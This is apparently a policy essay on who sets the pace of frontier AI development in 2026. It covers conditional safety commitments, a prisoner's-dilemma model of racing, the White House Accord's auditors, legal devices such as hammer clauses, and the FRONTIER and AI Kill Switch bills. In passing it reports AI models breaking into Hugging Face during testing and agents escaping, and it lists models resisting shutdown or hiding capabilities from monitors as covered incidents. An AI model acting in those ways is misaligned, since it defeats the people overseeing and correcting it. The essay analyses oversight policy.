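OpenAI had already made its own commitments conditional in April 2025. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before making an adjustment, it would have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

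Both changes are defensible. A promise to stop regardless of what rivals do means little if the company would drop it under pressure, and admitting that beforehand is more honest. Anthropic also promised to publish more about its risks and to acknowledge when they are high in absolute terms.

But the marginal risk argument resembles the excuse Thompson examined, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If it excuses one developer, it excuses all of them. For example, suppose three developers have safeguards that score 8, 8 and 5 out of 10. The third drops to 2, and the first two then drop to 3, each reasoning that the danger already exists. Both are still more careful than the third, and each may honestly believe that its own change added little risk, but together they have made the industry much less safe.

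Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. No third party had that authority over the whole industry when Anthropic rewrote its policy.

### What developers asked governments to do

In early June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems might become able to design and build their own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. It suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted a pause only if several well-funded developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. The same week, OpenAI argued that decisions about the pace of development "should not be left to any one lab", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

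In his June 10 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for measures a single country could take. He contrasted the speed of AI with the slowness of legislation and called for mandatory tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research. If models fail to meet high safety standards, he wrote, their release "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety" (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). The Commerce Department soon blocked two Anthropic models, but without the tests or standards he had asked Congress to put into law.

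On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,100 employees of leading developers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

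The government was poorly prepared to answer these requests. In *‘It feels like early COVID’*, CNN's Gold found little agreement inside the White House about who was responsible for overseeing AI. CAISI, the federal testing centre, had about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year. In May the White House told it to delete an announcement about testing agreements with three developers, and later told it to stop communicating with the public.

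Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's clearest reply in September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter.

While developers were asking governments to set a pace, some of the most active state legislators were asking the developers to do it. On September 3, five sponsors of the frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*. They asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, with outside verification, because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They said this was no substitute for government action, and they had already passed laws themselves.

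Amodei offered a plan later that month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said that AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer, largely because AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits outside evaluators, with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
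3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that parts of the second are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is an obvious difficulty, since rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include mandatory testing and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

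### A prisoner's dilemma with two developers

The developers' argument is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

Two developers, A and B, share a market worth 100. Each can slow down or race. If they choose the same, they get 50 each. If only one races, it takes 80 and leaves 20 for the other. A catastrophe would cost each of them 200. Its probability is 5% if both slow down, 15% if one races and 25% if both race. Subtracting the expected loss from each developer's share of the market gives these results:

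| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets −10, B gets 50 |
| A races | A gets 50, B gets −10 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A and B each gain 10 by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get nothing. Each could have had 40 if both had held back. A developer that holds back alone here reduces the danger but loses most of its market, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma one regulator could fix the problem for everybody.

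A fine of more than 10 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for both developers, so neither would have to pay it. A developer can therefore sincerely want a rule that it would not follow on its own.

The developers might also both slow down without a regulator if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each slows down as long as the other does, and races forever once the other has raced. Racing then gains a developer 10 once and loses it 40 in every later round. Slowing down is worthwhile as long as a developer values each round at least a fifth as much as the one before. But each has to see what the other is doing, which is why outside evaluators matter to Amodei's plan. The threat of retaliation also depends on there being later rounds, so it would not deter a developer that expected one burst of speed to give it a permanent lead.

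The result depends heavily on how much a developer would lose in a catastrophe. Racing brings a developer 30 more of the market and adds 10 percentage points to the risk, so it is worthwhile only if that developer would lose less than 300 in a catastrophe. At 400, each would do better to slow down even if the other raced. Some people at these companies think AI could kill everyone, so they should presumably set that loss far above any share of a market.

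They can still defend racing if they think slowing down alone would barely reduce the risk. If it lowered the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point instead of ten, racing would still be the better choice until the cost reached 3,000. If the less careful developer took the lead, slowing down could even make a catastrophe more likely, as Anthropic's policy suggests. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much one developer could reduce the risk by slowing down.

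### Could a developer slow down alone?

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the July statement, "It is their company. They could just stop." The companies do have the power to stop, and they have used it briefly. Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model from the public in April because it was so good at finding security flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

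OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September and did not obviously fall behind. That is only weak evidence about the effects of a longer pause, because OpenAI may have finished most of Astra's training before the breach.

Anthropic answers that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going (The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). This is plausible if the pause lasts a year or more and several developers are close together. But Amodei weakened the argument when he conceded in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If that is true, a leader that eased off should slow its rivals at least a little.

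Developers also have many options between stopping and racing. One could spend an extra two months testing each model and lose some sales without leaving the market. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to taking only one step alone, admitting evaluators, which helps verify a slower pace but doesn't produce one. He announced more voluntary steps in November. The developers are right that no company can make the whole frontier slow down, which is a narrower claim than they usually make, but each can slow its own work and accept the losses.

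Bessent's argument applies the same dilemma to countries and has the same gap, because he treated China's refusal as a fact when neither he nor the developers could know what China would accept without asking. The two governments did agree in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The argument also does not apply to every precaution, since an evaluator inside Anthropic's offices does little to help a Chinese developer catch up.

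### Are the requests self-serving?

Critics have long suspected that large AI companies ask for regulation because it would keep smaller competitors out. A company with billions in revenue can more easily afford mandatory tests and audits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's June proposal was really a call to slow down, and told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead".

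The proposals only partly fit this suspicion. Anthropic says regulators should try to spare smaller developers, and a power to block the most capable models would apply first to the companies that make them. Anthropic also kept supporting such a power after the Commerce Department used a crude version of it against the company. But a limit on the rate of progress could protect whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect.

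Karpf's objection to the evaluators is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In a newsletter about Amodei's article, Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator that Anthropic invited can report a problem, but it can't fine the company or stop a training run.

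Companies' actions when a legislature takes up their request are better evidence of their positions than their essays. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the five sponsors, has accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Both accounts may be true, since a company can willingly adopt a precaution it controls and resist the same precaution as a legal duty.

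### The White House Accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of oversight under the accord: internal controls to monitor the models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

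The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into laws or regulations might eventually make sense.

In December the White House published dates for the commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene the board committee. The schedule includes no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

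Each company therefore chooses its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's own board. The companies also set the standard, separately through their internal rules and together through regular meetings they agreed to hold on best practices. This is weaker than the FAA's arrangement with Boeing, in which the government at least wrote the rules and issued the certificate.

Ordinary companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts, but those auditors apply accounting standards that their clients did not write. After the Enron scandal, Congress also created a public board to inspect the auditors' work. AI auditors have no comparable standards yet, and a demanding auditor could lose its client to a more lenient one.

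Anthropic's policy shows how a company could make its auditor more independent. Outside organisations that review its risk reports, and the people who do the work, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue. The trust must approve the reviewer, and a full review ends with public findings. Anthropic has to commission such a review only for highly capable models whose reports it has heavily redacted, or when the trust asks for one. The six companies could adopt rules like these for every audit under the accord without waiting for Congress.

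The accord is better than nothing. It commits six competitors to the same precautions within a few months, and the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken public promise as deceptive. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A public board that approved the auditors and set their standards would remove much of the conflict of interest.

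### The four questions

Each developer could slow its own work, but only governments could set a pace for the whole industry. In the United States, a general limit would probably need an act of Congress.

Anthropic decided in 2023 that it would pause under certain conditions, and in 2026 it made most of that decision depend on what its rivals did. Developers' requests that government set the industry's pace were reasonable, because no developer controls that pace. But a company was passing the buck when it used the lack of a common rule to avoid deciding its own pace. The administration refused to slow the race and left safety controls to the companies, so government and the companies each left part of the question to the other.

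Congress could act on the developers' requests but had no duty to. The companies had promised to act on the accord, but it gives the government no power to enforce that promise.

In the meantime, the executives of a few companies decided how fast to develop AI. They kept releasing more capable models through the autumn, while some of them warned that the industry was moving too fast.

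## Legal devices that force a decision, and the case for leaving one open

Developers, agencies and Congress can each leave the pace of AI to the others because no law obliges any of them to set it. American legislators have faced this problem before, mostly in environmental and military policy. They have set deadlines, specified what happens if no decision is made, and arranged votes that were hard to avoid. These methods have worked better on agencies than on Congress.

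### Deadlines and hammer clauses

A *statutory deadline* requires an agency to act by a certain date, but agencies often miss these deadlines. A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that EPA had met only about 14% of the deadlines Congress had set for it. When an agency misses a deadline, someone has to sue to enforce it, and the lawsuit usually leads to a new deadline.

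A *hammer clause* makes a default rule take effect if an agency misses a deadline. Congress wrote several into the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 because it no longer trusted EPA to act promptly. EPA had to set treatment standards for hazardous waste in stages, starting with solvents and dioxins by November 8, 1986. If it failed, companies could not put that waste in landfills at all. Manufacturers that might otherwise have welcomed delay now needed EPA to finish. EPA published the first standards on November 7, one day before the deadline.

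For wastes with deadlines in 1988 and 1989, the default was less strict. Companies could still use a landfill if it met certain technical requirements and they certified that no practical treatment was available. EPA missed those deadlines for a number of wastes and finished work on them only in May 1990, when a complete ban was about to take effect. Under the same statute, then, EPA was more punctual when missing a deadline would have shut the landfills.

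The default can be an agency's own draft instead of a ban. Under a 1990 law on nutrition labels, the FDA's proposed rules would become final if it did not issue final rules within two years. The FDA missed the deadline by about two months, and during that time its proposed rules officially counted as final.

### Suits over unreasonable delay

Even when Congress has set no date, a court can order an agency to take a required action that it has "unreasonably delayed". Judges assess the delay with the *TRAC factors*, named after *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, a 1984 case about telephone charges. They expect an agency to follow a "rule of reason" and any timetable Congress has indicated. They tolerate less delay when health is at stake than when only money is, but they also consider what other work the agency would have to put off. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove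 bad faith.

Public Citizen, the group that later petitioned the FEC about faked campaign ads, used such a suit over hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer in workers. It petitioned the Occupational Safety and Health Administration for a stricter limit in 1993. The agency soon agreed that the existing limit was too weak and said it would propose a new one in 1995. It missed that date, but a federal appeals court declined to intervene in 1998. In 2002 the same court found the delay unreasonable. The suit forced the agency to issue a limit, which it did in February 2006, but could not dictate how strict that limit would be, and it was weaker than Public Citizen wanted.

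The rule also came 13 years after the petition, while developers now replace their best models within months. A plaintiff needs a legal duty to enforce. Someone could petition the FTC for a rule on testing frontier models and eventually force a reply, but the FTC could deny the petition.

### Forcing Congress to vote

No court can order Congress to vote, so Congress has to bind itself. Its best-known success in doing so is the closing of military bases. After a 1977 law made closures easier to resist, the Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade. Congress then handed the choice to a commission. Under the 1990 version, the commission reviewed the Pentagon's list and the president accepted or rejected it as a whole. An accepted list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution against it within 45 days. Members could not amend the list, so nobody could save one base by trading votes.

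If Congress did nothing, the bases therefore closed. Four rounds between 1988 and 1995 closed 97 major bases, and in 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against stopping a fifth round. Members with a base on the list could vote against the list and tell their voters so, knowing that the closures would go ahead.

The base-closure procedure worked because Congress already agreed that the country had too many bases and only needed a way to choose which to close. When that agreement weakened, Congress refused the Pentagon's requests for another round of closures. Members now disagree about what AI regulation should achieve, and a voting procedure can't resolve that disagreement.

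A painful default does not always produce a compromise either. In 2011 Congress gave a committee of 12 members until late November to agree on at least $1.2 trillion in deficit reduction. If they failed, automatic cuts would hit defence and domestic programmes. Leaders of both parties called the cuts unacceptable, but the committee still failed, and the cuts began in March 2013. Weaver's theory of blame avoidance would predict this, because members can disown an automatic cut more easily than one they voted for.

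### Advice and consent for government AI

The most ambitious proposal for AI also changes what happens when Congress doesn't act. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) wants Congress to bar the executive branch from using AI for certain purposes unless a statute approves the particular system. The uses he suggests restricting include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.

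O'Keefe argues that the soldiers and civil servants who now do this work have reasons to resist abuse, because they have their own values and can face prosecution for obeying an illegal order. An AI system might obey without hesitation and do the work of an entire bureaucracy. He concludes that its design could matter as much as the choice of a department head, whom the Senate must confirm. He imagines a system that combines government records, purchased data and security footage to find unreported crimes. An honest government could use it to catch more criminals, but a malicious one could use it to investigate only its opponents.

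The president would send Congress a detailed description of the system, including its safeguards, test results and authorized users. The two branches would negotiate, and Congress would approve the deployment through an ordinary bill, perhaps with an expiry date. Employees and vendors who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress would approve narrow AI systems in advance, along with testing and development. O'Keefe admits that officials could abuse the testing exemption, but thinks careful drafting can prevent it.

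He prefers this to general rules because nobody can foresee every design choice, whereas Congress can judge a finished system. It would also reverse the ratchet Justice Gorsuch described, which makes delegated power hard to take back, because the president would have to ask for each new power. But Congress would first have to enact the ban, and the president would be asked to sign a limit on their own power.

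The obvious objection is that Congress would deadlock. O'Keefe answers that automating the executive without closer oversight would be disastrous, that early Congresses controlled details as small as soldiers' rations, and that Congress could hire its own AI experts. These points don't show that Congress would decide well or on time. His better defence is that if Congress deadlocked, prosecutions would by default stay with people. But that default could also keep out a system that would have prevented serious crimes. The plan would cover much of the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support, but his list of candidates doesn't include autonomous weapons abroad.

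### A commission on AI risk

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) asks less of Congress. She wants a bipartisan commission of legislators, former officials, developers, public interest groups and independent experts to issue a first report within six months. The commission would consider the federal government's role, the duties of developers and deployers, how to share information about risks, and which international agreements are most urgent. She would require embedded reviewers and a government safety review without waiting for the report.

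Baird's precedents are the commissions that rethought US intelligence after the Cold War and after the September 11 attacks. The post-September 11 commission is encouraging, because Congress enacted major intelligence reforms within five months of its 2004 report. Baird credits the post-Cold War commission with urging attention to terrorism years before most Americans understood the threat, but its warning did not prevent the attacks. Congress also created a commission on AI and national security in 2018, but its 2021 report did not lead to general duties for frontier developers.

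Her plan includes no guaranteed vote and no default, so Congress could simply do nothing with the commission's recommendations. Congress could also promise to vote on them without amendments, as it has done with trade agreements. But a chamber can change its own rules, so a majority could probably still avoid the vote.

### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 would give agencies new power over frontier models. The broader one, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) from Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four colleagues, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. The under secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and rules for licensing outside assessors.

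The bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed assessor. The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk and report at least every six months. This is stronger than the White House accord, which lets companies choose any auditor. Assessors would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and they could lose their licences if models they had verified proved too dangerous. The bill doesn't itself require developers to adopt the assessor's corrections, but the under secretary's rules could.

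A serious weakness in the dates is that the duty to hire an assessor would begin only a year after the under secretary licensed the first one. If that never happened, large developers would still have to publish frameworks after one year and hire auditors to check compliance with them, but nobody outside the company would have to judge whether its risks were acceptable. The bill would meanwhile preempt the state laws on frontier safety, which Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies as the target of preemption. Delay would suit a developer that wanted light regulation. Congress could reverse that incentive by leaving the state laws in force until the under secretary licensed the first assessor. Developers who wanted preemption would then press the under secretary to act quickly, as manufacturers needed EPA to do in 1986.

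Obernolte and Trahan's June draft limited preemption to three years, which would have forced Congress to reconsider it, but the July bill has no expiry date.

The bill lets the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new written finding. An assessor who sees such a risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary doesn't have to respond.

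The bill would make these orders the only way for the government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That looks like a response to the June 12 letter to Anthropic, but it might not prevent another one. Lutnick cited the danger of foreign military use, and a future secretary could argue that this is a different ground from catastrophic risk. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a court might still never review an order that the secretary withdrew after 18 days, as in June.

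The second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is narrower. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would give the Homeland Security secretary 90 days to require companies to be able to shut down their most expensive models. After a "covered incident", the secretary could order a shutdown or a milder measure, and a company that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day. Covered incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding a capability from a monitor, or doing something unintended that kills at least ten people.

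In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu cites AI agents' hacks of other companies as the reason for urgency. But the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion no longer applies once a model escapes its test, but the bill's text doesn't settle the point.

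The bill does use one default well. A company can ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and if the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The order stays in force, but the secretary can't stall the company by ignoring its request.

| Proposal | Who decides | Standard | Deadline | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: rules and assessors | Under secretary of commerce and licensed assessors | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | 180 days for rules | Frameworks and compliance audits still begin; assessment of the risk does not |
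| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | None for a first order | The model stays in use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary | A covered incident has occurred | 90 days for rules | No duty to build a shutdown mechanism |
| O'Keefe | Congress, by statute | Congress's judgment of each system | None | The government may not use the system |
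| Baird | The commission advises, then Congress | None yet | Six months for a first report | Nothing changes |

Neither bill has a hammer clause for late rules. A court could order the secretaries to meet the deadlines, because each deadline requires a specific act. A firm waiting for an assessor's licence would have the clearest standing to sue.

### Prospects after the midterm elections

Congress is unlikely to pass either bill before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, when both would expire. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House sent that bill to two committees on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action as of September.

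Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in January to a Congress more inclined to regulate, but Trump could still veto them. The FRONTIER Act has a better chance of being signed than the Kill Switch Act because it includes the preemption Trump has asked for. The Kill Switch Act has nothing comparable for him, although another escape by an AI agent could quickly change the politics. O'Keefe's rule would limit the president's own use of AI, so it probably has to wait for a different president or a very large majority. A commission would be the easiest to pass, partly because creating one doesn't commit anyone to further action.

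### The case for leaving a question open

All these devices are based on the premise that a decision is better than none. The law professor Alexander Bickel disagreed, at least for courts. In the early 1960s he defended the "passive virtues", his term for the techniques judges use to avoid ruling. Striking down a law stops it, and upholding it lends it legitimacy. A court that declines to rule does neither, and the argument continues among people whom voters can remove.

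In the mid-1950s, soon after ruling against school segregation, the Supreme Court avoided deciding a challenge to Virginia's ban on interracial marriage. It unanimously struck down such bans in 1967. Waiting may have protected the school ruling from an even fiercer backlash, but couples lived under the bans for another decade. Gerald Gunther, another law professor, mocked Bickel's position as "100% insistence on principle, 20% of the time".

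Bickel's argument suits broad questions of principle, such as whether a chatbot's words are speech. Judge Conway declined to settle that question in *Garcia*, and a hasty answer could have exposed chatbots to censorship or put safety laws at risk. Waiting did little harm because the family's case went ahead anyway. The argument is a poor fit for the release of a particular model, because a regulator who declines to rule lets the release happen.

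The political scientist Martin Landau offered a different defence in 1969, when reformers wanted to remove duplication from government. He argued that duplication makes a system reliable, as it does in an airliner. If three reviewers each catch a dangerous model 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will catch it 99.2% of the time. Putting one agency in charge would remove that protection.

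Landau's arithmetic depends on each reviewer reviewing carefully. If each relaxes because the others are watching and catches only 30% of dangerous models, the three together catch 66%, fewer than one diligent reviewer would. Even if all three are diligent, a 10% chance that the developer's test report misleads them all lowers their combined detection rate from 99.2% to about 89%. And if each reviewer can block a release and wrongly blocks 10% of safe models, the three together block 27% of them.

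So overlap protects well against hidden errors, such as the one in MCAS, when reviewers gather their own evidence. That is a reason to require several bodies to look for such errors, but it doesn't justify a system in which none of them has to.

A third argument is that early rules make early mistakes hard to correct. In 1958 Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Chemists later learned to detect minute traces, and in 1992 a federal appeals court held that EPA could not make exceptions even for negligible risks from pesticides in processed food. Congress took four more years to change that rule. The FRONTIER Act could create the same problem, because it lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it. If smaller models became dangerous, as Newsom warned they might when he vetoed SB 1047, only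 Congress could extend the Act to them.

Deadlines can also cause mistakes. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, a deadline for reviewing AI models could lead to careless approvals, especially if the regulator's silence counted as approval.

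### When harm can't be undone

Waiting is most attractive when people will learn from it and can still correct mistakes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous, and everyone will know within a year whether it is. A rule that fully prevents the harm costs 4 in the first year and 16 afterwards. If the danger is real and nobody regulates it, the harm is 5 in the first year and 100 later. The table gives the expected cost of three policies, first if a later rule can still prevent the later harm, and then if the first year makes that harm unavoidable.

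| Policy | Later harm still preventable | Later harm unavoidable after a year without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a year, then regulate if it would help | 4.2 | 21 |
| One-year rule, renewed only if the danger is real | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Permanent rule now | 20 | 20 |

Waiting is the least harmful policy in the first case and the most harmful in the second. Biased recruitment software is closer to the first, since a company can fix it and compensate applicants. A model that helps someone release a contagious pathogen belongs in the second, as does one whose weights criminals have already downloaded. Deaths linked to chatbots are harder to place, because society can learn from the first deaths and change the rules, but the families can't get back the people they lost.

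The example favors waiting, because a year without a catastrophe may reveal little about a rare one. It also favors the one-year rule, because temporary measures often last, as the emergency declared over the Iranian hostages has. If officials renewed the rule whatever they learned, the loss would be 20, about the same as from waiting when the harm can't be undone.
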